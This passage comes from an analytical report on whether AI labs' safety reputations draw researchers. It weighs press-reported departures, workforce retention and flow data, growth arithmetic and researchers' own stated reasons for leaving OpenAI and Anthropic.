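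Groups with no particular connection to safety have also moved together. Fletcher and Khan describe the founding of Thinking Machines Lab as the second large coordinated departure from OpenAI. Many of its founders had worked on the later stages of training GPT-4o, in which developers adjust how a model behaves. Three of them, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. The same week, Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more of the start-up's researchers were leaving, including Lia Guy, who was also going to OpenAI.

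Even so, Thinking Machines lost people more slowly than OpenAI's AGI safety group did. By late July 2026, 13 of its 42 original members had left, according to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). That is 31% in well over a year, at a company that had become known for losing staff. The safety group lost 47% in eight months, so ordinary turnover in the industry probably doesn't explain all of the group's departures.

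### Moves in the other direction

Most accounts of researchers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic include Schulman, but fewer mention how soon he left Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported the second move in February 2025 but could not establish the reason for it. The startup, Thinking Machines, where he became chief scientist, had not yet announced its name or released a product, so it had hardly any safety reputation to attract him. If his arrival at Anthropic counts as evidence that safety-minded people prefer the company, his departure must be considered too.

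Weng is a more striking case because she had run safety work at OpenAI and later went back. She announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines, and she rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She now leads a team working on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to speed up the development of better ones. This is mostly capability research by the definitions used here. Three of the four co-founders who had left Thinking Machines by then had gone back to OpenAI.

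Her return also suggests that safety was never the main reason she first left. Fletcher and Khan had grouped her 2024 departure with other exits by people who favoured a more cautious approach than Altman's. But she did not publicly criticise OpenAI when she left, according to Huxiu. Someone who had lost faith in the company's approach to safety would also be unlikely to return to help it build self-improving AI. She may have changed her mind, or OpenAI may have changed, but these explanations seem less likely.

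Scandinaro is the only person in the table who went directly from Anthropic to OpenAI. A single case could easily be a fluke, but only three people went directly the other way.

Google DeepMind has no row, although it has employed safety researchers throughout these years. The prominent people who left Google for rivals did other kinds of work. Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby were among the former Google researchers who had joined Anthropic by June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI.

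Most of DeepMind's safety researchers probably stayed, though some may have left without press coverage. Those who stayed may have trusted DeepMind's approach to safety enough that Anthropic had little extra to offer. They may also have stayed because DeepMind is based in London, and for many of its staff a job at a Californian rival could mean moving to another continent. The absence of moves is consistent with either explanation.

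### How the press shapes the list

Most of the names come from journalists, who report on people their readers have heard of, so the table includes many team leaders, vice-presidents and co-founders. Goldman's list of 2024 departures is unusual in naming several researchers without senior titles, and those are the people whose next employers went unreported. A junior alignment researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google would probably have attracted no coverage.

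Reporters are also more likely to notice a departure that fits a story they are already telling. Suppose that ten safety researchers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and ten had moved the other way, and that the press had reported three of the moves to Anthropic and one of the moves to OpenAI. The published record would then match the table. The 2024 exits suggest that the true numbers weren't equal, but four reported moves are too few to rule out that they were.

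Familiar stories also affect how reporters explain departures. Fortune (2024) placed Brundage's exit in a string of resignations that included Murati's, and described many of them as explicitly or probably connected with safety. Murati had said only that she wanted time to explore, and she then founded a company that competes with OpenAI. Fortune's 2025 article suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some top engineers, but its clearest example was Leike, a safety researcher. The article didn't show that safety mattered to Parmar or Houlsby.

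Details in press reports can also be wrong. Gizmodo's 2024 article listed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, among those who had quit OpenAI, although he has said the company fired him. It also mentioned Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left by then but did not mainly work on safety. Gizmodo's July 2026 timeline of safety leaders leaving OpenAI is more careful, and its writer admitted he might be missing some details.

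### People who stayed

People who stay in the same job make no news, and a list of moves can also miss the safety staff a lab loses by reassigning them to other work. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam, who had led the team, became the company's chief futurist and resigned about five months later. Nobody reported whether the others stayed in their new positions. The table also omits Aleksander Madry's 2024 transfer from preparedness to AI reasoning, though Fortune (2025) noted that safety remained a related part of his new job.

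The table includes Heidecke's exit from OpenAI in July 2026 but leaves out two senior safety people who stayed and took on more responsibility. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Saachi Jain, who already led safety teams there, took over from Heidecke on an interim basis.

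Roughly 16 of the 30 people Kokotajlo counted also stayed at OpenAI through the worst eight months its safety staff are known to have had. Some moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. A few may have stayed because leaving would have lost them money, and others because they thought they could do more good there. Hardly anyone has asked them for their reasons, which matter as much as those of the people who left.

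### The network study and the boundary problem

Fletcher and Khan tried to get beyond single cases by mapping a network of people and organisations. Each line on the map represents a relationship, which could be a job, a research collaboration or an investment. The map therefore shows how closely the industry is connected, but a company with many lines hasn't necessarily hired many people. Most of the people on the map are leaders, so it is also biased towards famous people.

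It is most useful here as evidence of how often senior people of every kind move. Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI, and the founders of Thinking Machines had averaged three to four. Kyle Kosic, an engineer, left OpenAI to co-found xAI in 2023 and returned a year later. Shazeer left Google in 2021, returned in 2024, and left again in 2026. At that pace, a six-year list would show many exits from almost any group of senior AI researchers, even one with no interest in safety.

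In May 2026, Fletcher and Khan published their finding that safety-minded people left OpenAI, while commercially minded people stayed or returned. Weng, OpenAI's former vice-president of research and safety, returned two months later.

She could be reclassified as a capability researcher because of her new job, but then the pattern would be true partly by definition. A fair test would classify people by the work they did before they moved, though that work isn't always easy to classify. Fletcher and Khan describe Dario Amodei as OpenAI's former vice-president of research, while The Decoder describes him as its former head of safety. He had led both safety teams and the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so either label is defensible.

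These choices change the counts substantially because the numbers are small. If Schulman counts as a capability researcher, the confirmed moves by safety researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic fall from three to two. If the four founders who worked mainly on capabilities count as safety researchers because they left over safety, the moves to new companies rise from seven to eleven.

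## Workforce data on retention and flows between labs

Most of the 23 people in the list of named moves were team leaders, founders or researchers at one company. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and Zeki Data, a British company that analyses career records, have published figures covering far more people, most of whom are not prominent enough for press coverage. These figures are much better for measuring how often people move, but they don't include people's reasons for moving. Neither company separates safety researchers from other staff.

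### How long people stay

SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report*, published in May 2025, put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. SignalFire follows careers mainly through public LinkedIn profiles, and these figures cover employees in general, not just engineers or researchers.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the rate probably describes about 100 people. If 100 people each have an 80% chance of staying, the number who stay will often differ from 80 by four or more, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind means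 very little.

In a group this small, the founders also affect the retention rate. Eight people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and their profiles presumably show them joining around the beginning of 2021. If all eight stayed for two years, then 72 of the other 92 people did, or 78%, the same as at DeepMind.

The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023. If SignalFire followed 250 of them, and everyone decided independently whether to stay, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 60.

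Meta's 64% is not really comparable because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI laboratory separately. The figure covers the whole company, which announced about 21,000 layoffs between November 2022 and March 2023, and a LinkedIn profile usually shows that a job ended but not whether the person resigned. DeepMind's figure may count some people as having stayed when they were waiting to leave. Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to clauses that keep them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full salary.

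Nolan also described the 80% as the retention rate for people hired over the last two years. By that definition, 80% would be much easier to reach, because someone who joined last month would count as retained.

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), published in June, doesn't update the retention or flow figures for the labs. It compares their organisation charts with those of large technology companies and concludes that the two are becoming similar. Gergely (2026), in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, a newsletter for software engineers, still gave the old figures of 80%, 78% and 67% that month. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even if all 940 had stayed, they would make up only 18% of the later workforce, and the group SignalFire studied would make up about 2%.

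According to the 2026 report, about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year. Anthropic's two-year retention of 80% is equivalent to about 10.6% leaving each year, and OpenAI's 67% to about 18%. So Anthropic kept its early staff about as well as a large technology company keeps its engineers, while OpenAI's rate of departures was unusually high. Reasons to leave OpenAI seem to explain the gap between the labs better than any special ability of Anthropic's to keep staff. But new recruits usually leave more often than longer-serving staff, so Anthropic may have done better than the comparison suggests.

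### Flow ratios and the size of the labs

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. These two figures are probably the most widely quoted evidence that Anthropic is winning the competition for talent.

It isn't clear what SignalFire divided by what. "Eight times more likely" suggests that it compared each engineer's chance of moving, but it may simply have counted the moves in each direction. It didn't publish the counts. If the 8 to 1 is a ratio of raw counts, it needs a correction for the size of the two companies:

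ratio per person = ratio of counts × (staff at Anthropic ÷ staff at OpenAI)

If OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic, for example, 8 to 1 would become 4 to 1 per person.

According to The Information's figures, OpenAI was about 4.4 times as large as Anthropic in early 2023 and about 2.6 times as large later that year, when it had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. Adjusting for size would reduce the 8-to-1 ratio to about 1.8 to 1 with the earlier figure and 3.1 to 1 with the later one. The preference for Anthropic over DeepMind would disappear only if DeepMind had about 11 times as many engineers as Anthropic. Anthropic probably keeps an advantage over both rivals after the correction, but a much smaller one.

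The ratios may also rest on very few people. Anthropic was small and lost few staff, so few of its engineers must have gone to any one rival. If 24 engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and three moved the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1. If a fourth had also left for OpenAI without updating their profile, the true ratio would be 6 to 1. Jackson named two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta and whose public profiles didn't yet show it. People who join Anthropic can be slow to update their profiles too, but one missing move changes the ratio much more when it is missing from the smaller number.

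### Zeki's figures for researchers and engineers

Data from the company Zeki are newer and cover a more relevant group. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies, based on public information that Zeki compiled in August 2026. Zeki included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that several labs give to most of their technical employees. It left out managers, executives, interns, and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. It may have missed people with little public information about them.

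The main results appear below beside SignalFire's retention figures. The dates differ, so DeepMind's arrivals-to-departures ratio isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
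| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic gained much of that share, but so did Mistral, a French AI company.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic was the most popular destination, as expected if a safety reputation attracts talent. But Meta and OpenAI together took 35%, and neither has Anthropic's reputation for caution. The current and former DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed also gave reasons unrelated to safety.

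Zeki compared the expertise of people who left DeepMind with that of people who joined. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of the leavers and 15.6% of the joiners. DeepMind could still have gained more of these specialists than it lost, although Nolan called the difference a net loss. If two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. Nolan also mentioned gains and losses in several other fields, including robotics and computer vision, but none in safety.

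### How growth raises the arrivals-to-departures ratio

A ratio of 22 looks like proof that almost nobody wants to leave Anthropic. Much of it comes from growth. Suppose that a lab starts the year with N people, hires H and loses D. Its growth rate g and its arrivals-to-departures ratio R are:

g = (H − D) / N

R = H / D

Replacing H with R × D in the first equation gives the exit rate, the fraction of the starting staff that the lab loses in a year:

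D / N = g / (R − 1)

Anthropic's departure rate is 1.52 / 21, or about 7%, and OpenAI's is 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21%. OpenAI therefore lost people at roughly three times Anthropic's rate, although the two ratios, 22 and 5.7, differ by a factor of almost four.

These exit rates are only illustrative, because they combine average growth rates since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by only 50% in 2025, its exit rate was 11%. Anthropic's figure is somewhat more reliable, because its total headcount grew at about 169% a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026. That is close to Zeki's average for its technical staff and would give an exit rate of 8%. The method can fail badly when the dates don't match. For example, DeepMind's average growth of 27% gives an exit rate of 2.5% with the ratio from 2023, and 27% with the ratio from 2026.

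Rearranging the formula shows what growth does when people are equally willing to leave every lab:

R = 1 + g / (exit rate)

| Yearly growth | Arrivals per departure if 10% of staff leave each year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 27% (DeepMind's average) | 3.7 |
| 97% (OpenAI's average) | 10.7 |
| 152% (Anthropic's average) | 16.2 |

Growth alone puts the three labs in the order that Zeki found, but it explains only about half of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's slower departures explain the rest. If OpenAI had kept its own growth rate but lost people as slowly as Anthropic, its ratio would have been about 14, roughly halfway between its actual 5.7 and Anthropic's 22.

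DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures could have fallen from 12 to 2 without any rise in its departure rate. A lab that loses 5% of its staff each year has a ratio of 12 when it grows by 55% and a ratio of 2 when it grows by 5%. The recent exits of well-known people suggest that the departure rate did rise, but the ratio can't show by how much.

A lab's growth depends partly on its reputation, since it can't expand if nobody accepts its offers. It also depends on how much money the lab has raised and how well its products sell.

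### Do the two datasets agree?

The exit rates allow a rough check on SignalFire's retention figures. Losing 7% of staff a year would leave Anthropic with about 86% after two years, and losing 21% would leave OpenAI with about 63%. SignalFire reported 80% and 67%. The close match is partly luck, because SignalFire and the source of the exit rates used different methods, years and groups of employees. Still, Anthropic appears in both datasets to have lost people considerably more slowly than OpenAI.

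SignalFire's hiring ratios are much harder to reconcile with the rest. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) defined the ratio as the number of engineers a company hires for every one who leaves, which is almost the same measure as Zeki's. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported ratios of 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Zeki's figure for Anthropic is about eight times as high as SignalFire's.

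Some of this could come from the choice of jobs, since SignalFire counted ordinary software and data engineers as well as machine-learning specialists. But the low ratio also conflicts with SignalFire's retention figure and Anthropic's growth. If about 10.6% of Anthropic's staff left each year and it hired 2.68 people for each of them, its headcount would grow by about 18% a year, but it more than tripled between late 2023 and the end of 2024. SignalFire must have used a different period or a less obvious method than dividing hires by departures. Its ranking of the labs does agree with Zeki's.

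### What flow ratio would a neutral market produce?

The correction for headcount also leaves out the number of vacancies. A lab that is hiring quickly will attract people from everywhere, even if they have no preference for it. Suppose that everyone who leaves a lab picks a new job at random from all the vacancies. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic are then proportional to OpenAI's departures multiplied by Anthropic's hires, and moves the other way to Anthropic's departures multiplied by OpenAI's hires. Dividing one by the other gives:

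expected flow ratio = R at Anthropic ÷ R at OpenAI = 22 / 5.7 ≈ 3.9

So about 4 to 1 would appear even if people who were changing jobs were indifferent between the two labs. If SignalFire's 8 to 1 is a ratio of counts, the remaining factor of about two is a sign of a real preference for Anthropic. (This comparison replaces the correction for headcount, which would otherwise count the difference in size twice.)

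The estimate is crude, since the moves in SignalFire's data are mostly older than Zeki's ratios and cover a broader set of engineers. It may also be unfair to Anthropic, because it takes the number of departures as given, and a good reputation could keep that number low.

### A typical employee has been there nine months

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated on 19 November 2026 that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based the estimate on the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has not published its own figure. He argued that so many recent hires could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven.

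Nine months sounds like evidence that people don't stay, but growth alone would produce it. If nobody ever leaves, median tenure is simply the time since the company was half its present size. Anthropic went from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months. At a steady rate of growth, that means:

monthly growth rate r = ln(5,300 / 940) / 21 ≈ 0.082

median tenure = ln 2 / r ≈ 8.4 months

A company growing this fast would have a median tenure of eight or nine months even if nobody left. If 10% of staff left each year, the median would fall only to about 7.6 months, so the estimate is almost useless for judging whether people are happy there.

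SignalFire's retention figure covers people who joined Anthropic when it was a small research company that had not yet released Claude to the public, or had only just done so. They may well have cared more about safety than later recruits. About half of the staff in September 2026 had arrived since the beginning of the year, when the company was already famous and very valuable. Nobody can calculate two-year retention for most of the current staff until 2028.

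### Applicants and offers

Applicant data could show a lab's appeal earlier than job changes do, because they include people who have not yet moved. But the data come from companies that sell interview preparation, whose customers are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

Gergely published figures from interviewing.io, which sells coaching for interviews at particular companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for 51% of coaching requests. OpenAI's share was 16%, about the same as Google's, so Anthropic's was about 35%. Gergely thought Anthropic had more momentum than OpenAI and had perhaps gained a "halo effect" from its apparently principled stance. Few people have linked ethics to the applicant data, and Gergely offered this link as an impression. Interviewing.io had only begun coaching people for interviews at the frontier labs that year.

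Dataford, a rival preparation site, found a different order. Amney (2026), in *Job Market Report 2026*, counted how often users opened the site's guides to particular companies between January and June 2026. Nvidia came first with 2,816 sessions, OpenAI second with 2,304, and Anthropic sixth with 1,716, behind Google, Databricks and Amazon. Anduril, which makes weapons, came eighth, so its line of work hadn't put off many of these applicants. Dataford attracts many data analysts and data scientists, while interviewing.io's customers pay for coaching aimed at a specific employer. This difference in users could explain why the results differ, but it also means that neither site represents the whole market.

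Offer acceptance is closer to a choice between employers. Interview Query's *Your Odds of Getting the Offer Have Never Been Lower* analysed 1.2 million interview reports from its own site and the employer-review site Glassdoor. Candidates had accepted 86.5% of the offers they reported from Anthropic and about 45% of those from OpenAI. For engineering and research jobs at Anthropic, the rate was 95%.

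People who accept a job seldom describe the interview online, so these acceptance rates are too low. Interview Query heard from a friend who had worked at one of the companies that candidates turned down its offers much less often than the data suggested. This bias should affect every company, though, and it would have to be far stronger at OpenAI to create a 40-point gap. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's offers are unusually attractive to technical staff.

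Business and design candidates declined 32% of Anthropic's offers, against 5% for engineers and researchers. At Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, the engineers declined more often than the other group. If these figures are right, Anthropic has some particular appeal to technical people. But a year earlier, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reported the opposite pattern, with an acceptance rate of 88% for technical jobs and 95% for jobs in sales and similar work. Different methods seem a more likely explanation than such a large change in Anthropic's appeal within a year.

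Anthropic's culture interview could raise the acceptance rate too, by removing candidates who are only mildly interested before they get an offer.

### Engineers in general, and safety researchers in particular

Job titles are the main reason these datasets can't isolate safety researchers. Someone who studies deception in AI models and someone who makes the same models faster may both be a "member of technical staff". An analyst could separate them by reading their publications or team pages, but SignalFire and Zeki have not published such a breakdown. The prediction that safety researchers will move to a safer lab more often than other staff therefore remains untested.

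Safety researchers are also too few to affect the totals much. Suppose SignalFire followed 300 recruits at OpenAI and 99 left within two years, which matches its reported retention rate of 67%. Even if all 14 of the departures Kokotajlo counted were among those 99, removing them would raise retention only to 201 out of 286, or 70%, still well below Anthropic's 80%. Most of the people who left OpenAI must have done other kinds of work.

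These data help the case for the talent motive in one way, because the commercial case depends on capability researchers, and technical staff in general moved to Anthropic in large numbers. If they came because of safety, its effect on Anthropic's hiring would be far bigger than the list of named safety researchers suggests. But the data contain no evidence that they came for that reason.

SignalFire offered several explanations in May 2025, none of them safety. It credited Anthropic's culture, including autonomy for researchers, open intellectual debate, flexible working, and career paths that don't force people into management. It added that developers liked Claude and might want to work on a product they used. It also said some movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", while DeepMind had a large, long-serving team.

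Journalists introduced the link to safety when they wrote about the report. In June 2025, Nolan added her own suggestion that safety had attracted some top engineers. Jackson went further in August, arguing that mission often matters more than pay to young AI researchers because most of them chose the field before it was lucrative. She also quoted Amodei, who said on a podcast that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission". Neither article contained data linking the retention or flow figures to safety, but readers who saw SignalFire's numbers in the press could easily think that SignalFire had found such a link.

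SignalFire's explanations are not much better supported. It attributed the points about culture to unnamed employees and judged Claude's popularity by "several informal measures". SignalFire's omission of safety from its list doesn't show that safety was unimportant, especially since it was writing for founders who wanted practices they could copy, and flexible working is easier to copy than a research programme on AI risk.

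Plausible explanations for why engineers stay can also be wrong. In August 2025, SignalFire tested whether engineers stay longer at companies that do a lot of open-source work (publishing code for anyone to use). Across more than 20 large technology companies, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.27. Nobody has run even a simple test like this for safety, and it would be difficult with only a handful of frontier labs.

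Research groups with no special connection to safety have also lost many members. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 researchers named on the AlphaFold2 paper, which described DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had left the company. Jackson reported that only three of the 14 researchers named on Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama models still worked at the company two years later.

### Is this pattern normal?

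Between 2010 and 2022, AI workers did not spread evenly among employers, and the leading employers changed, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Both patterns make Anthropic's rise weaker evidence of some special attraction. The study used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It classified a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left was AI-related.

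AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The share of AI workers' job moves that went to the top tenth of companies rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. For other workers, the share stayed at around 83%.

Companies attracted new AI workers slightly more than in proportion to the number they had already hired. Li and colleagues modelled a company's pull on new hires as k^α, where k is the number it has hired so far. In the United States, α was 1.046 for AI workers and 0.965 for others. A company with ten times as many past AI hires as another would therefore attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other workers. The effect is small, but an early lead in AI hiring tends to grow. The past hires themselves may not be the cause, since a company that has always been attractive or rich will have hired many people before and will keep doing so.

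The leading companies in the AI network changed more often than those in the network for other workers. Li and colleagues scored each company by how many workers it received from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core companies in the AI network stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. Companies outside the core were also about three times as likely to enter it in the AI network as in the other network.

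It is fairly common in this market for a new company to rise quickly and hire people away from established ones. This happened repeatedly before 2023, among employers that included banks, retailers and carmakers, most of which can't have risen because of a reputation for AI safety. Anthropic may have risen because of its safety reputation, but the speed of its rise doesn't show that.

The comparison is loose because the study covers only listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout the period. It also treats DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet. A typical company in the network was a large business with some AI staff, unlike a laboratory whose only product is AI. Li and colleagues found that companies whose position in the network improved sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar companies, but they caution that good business prospects may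 attract both workers and investors. The same could be true of Anthropic, whose staff and value grew enormously after 2023.

The researchers stopped at 2022 partly because their records of job changes became less complete after that year. SignalFire's comparison of the labs relies on profiles from 2023 and 2024. It used a different database, which may be better, but those profiles may also be incomplete because people can be slow to record a new job.

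Zeki's figures suggest that leadership has continued to change since then, as DeepMind has lost ground to Anthropic.

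## What departing and arriving researchers say

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki asked the people in its data why they had moved. A few researchers have publicly explained their moves, mostly in posts and essays and in one case in court testimony. Their statements are the most direct evidence about motives, but these researchers had money, friendships and reputations at stake, and most knew that journalists would read what they wrote.

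A complaint about safety is a reason to leave a lab, and a lab might fund safety research to prevent such departures. The complaint is evidence that a good safety reputation attracts staff only if the researcher then chooses another lab at least partly because of how that lab treats safety. If someone quits OpenAI over safety and goes to a university, no rival lab has gained a researcher.

### Complaints about OpenAI

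Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a series of posts in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they reached a breaking point. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised his superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Leike also wrote that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute".

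When he joined Anthropic later that month, he announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there and listed his planned research topics. People cite his move more often than any other as evidence that a safety reputation attracts talent, but he didn't compare the two companies' attitudes to safety. Given his stated reasons for leaving OpenAI, he very probably preferred Anthropic's attitude, but readers have to infer this.

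John Schulman's statement three months later was almost the reverse. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he expected to find "people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in" at Anthropic. He said he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, whose leaders he called very committed to investing in it. By his own account, then, the work and the colleagues attracted him, and a lab with a strong alignment group can offer both whatever outsiders think of its conduct.

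Sam Altman explained the departures of safety researchers by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This is a casual account of a serious problem, but it is an awkward admission for a chief executive, and it agrees with what many of the departing researchers said.

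Distrust of Altman is hard to separate from worry about safety. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". In OpenAI's court case with Elon Musk, former board member Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the safety review of a model before its launch in India. Someone who quits because they no longer believe the boss's assurances about safety is objecting to his honesty as well as to his handling of risk. A rival might attract that person by having a more trustworthy chief executive, even if it did no more safety research.

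Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in the same case. According to The Cool Down's *Sam Altman*, she said the company had dissolved two long-term safety teams and become more product-driven, and that she quit because she believed it had abandoned its safety commitments. Her account deserves more weight than a social media post because lying under oath is a crime, but she gave it long after she left.

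Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for what would follow. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks, as the communications and lobbying departments gained influence over what could be published. Kokotajlo went on to run a forecasting non-profit, and Campbell also moved to a non-profit.

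### When all the labs look bad

Leike, Kokotajlo and Campbell complained about OpenAI in particular, while several later critics objected to the whole industry. Miles Brundage, whose team advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, wrote in October 2024 that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for it (quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, 2026). He also wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

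Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years. The following January he wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would come under pressure from others that cut corners. He also criticised OpenAI specifically in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, where he discussed changes in its culture and its contentious move from a non-profit towards a for-profit structure.

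A person with these views may still think that one lab is better than another, and work for neither. In the model from the first section, suppose that a researcher values the safety standing of OpenAI at minus $2.0 million a year and that of Anthropic at minus $1.5 million, and that both offer $1.0 million in pay. OpenAI is then worth minus $1.0 million to this person and Anthropic minus $0.5 million. A job outside the industry that pays $0.2 million beats both. Anthropic's better reputation is worth half a million dollars a year to this researcher and still doesn't recruit them. (The figures are invented.)

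David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and wrote about it in *The Atlantic*. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). After three and a half years, he called himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). So he had stayed through the 2024 departures, when colleagues made similar complaints.

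Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing products, then looking for problems and improving its guardrails. He thought this approach guaranteed periodic failures, and that the failures were growing with the models' abilities. He wanted labs to have layers of protection against human error, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control.

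A rival lab could in principle answer this complaint by hiring such people, and that might well impress someone like Robinson. But he agreed with others who had left, writing that AI companies in general weren't being nearly careful enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Researchers also leave on principle over issues largely unrelated to losing control of AI. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans to advertise in ChatGPT and the risk of manipulating users (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). She argued that OpenAI was following Facebook's path, with an "archive of human candor" that users had entrusted to it (Tech Brew, 2026). In the week Brundage left, another former researcher accused the company of breaking copyright law to train its models (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of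 yet another AI safety expert*, 2024).

A lab that wanted to keep Hitzig would have had to give up some advertising revenue, and more alignment research would not have helped. Press lists that include both her and Leike show that AI researchers care about ethics, which is a broader finding and less useful for explaining safety budgets.

### Leaving Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned the same week as Hitzig. His letter to colleagues, which he republished as *Why I Left Anthropic*, contains a lot of praise for them and only a general complaint, that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the company and in society. He wrote that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He was worried about the peril from a whole series of connected crises, including AI.

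Sharma had arrived two years earlier, after his doctorate, because he wanted to contribute to AI safety, and he felt he had achieved what he came to do. He planned to write, explore a poetry degree and do more coaching and community work. That hardly amounts to a resignation over safety policy, but Entrepreneur grouped his departure with those of Hitzig and two xAI co-founders, and described all four as reflecting a conflict between safety and revenue.

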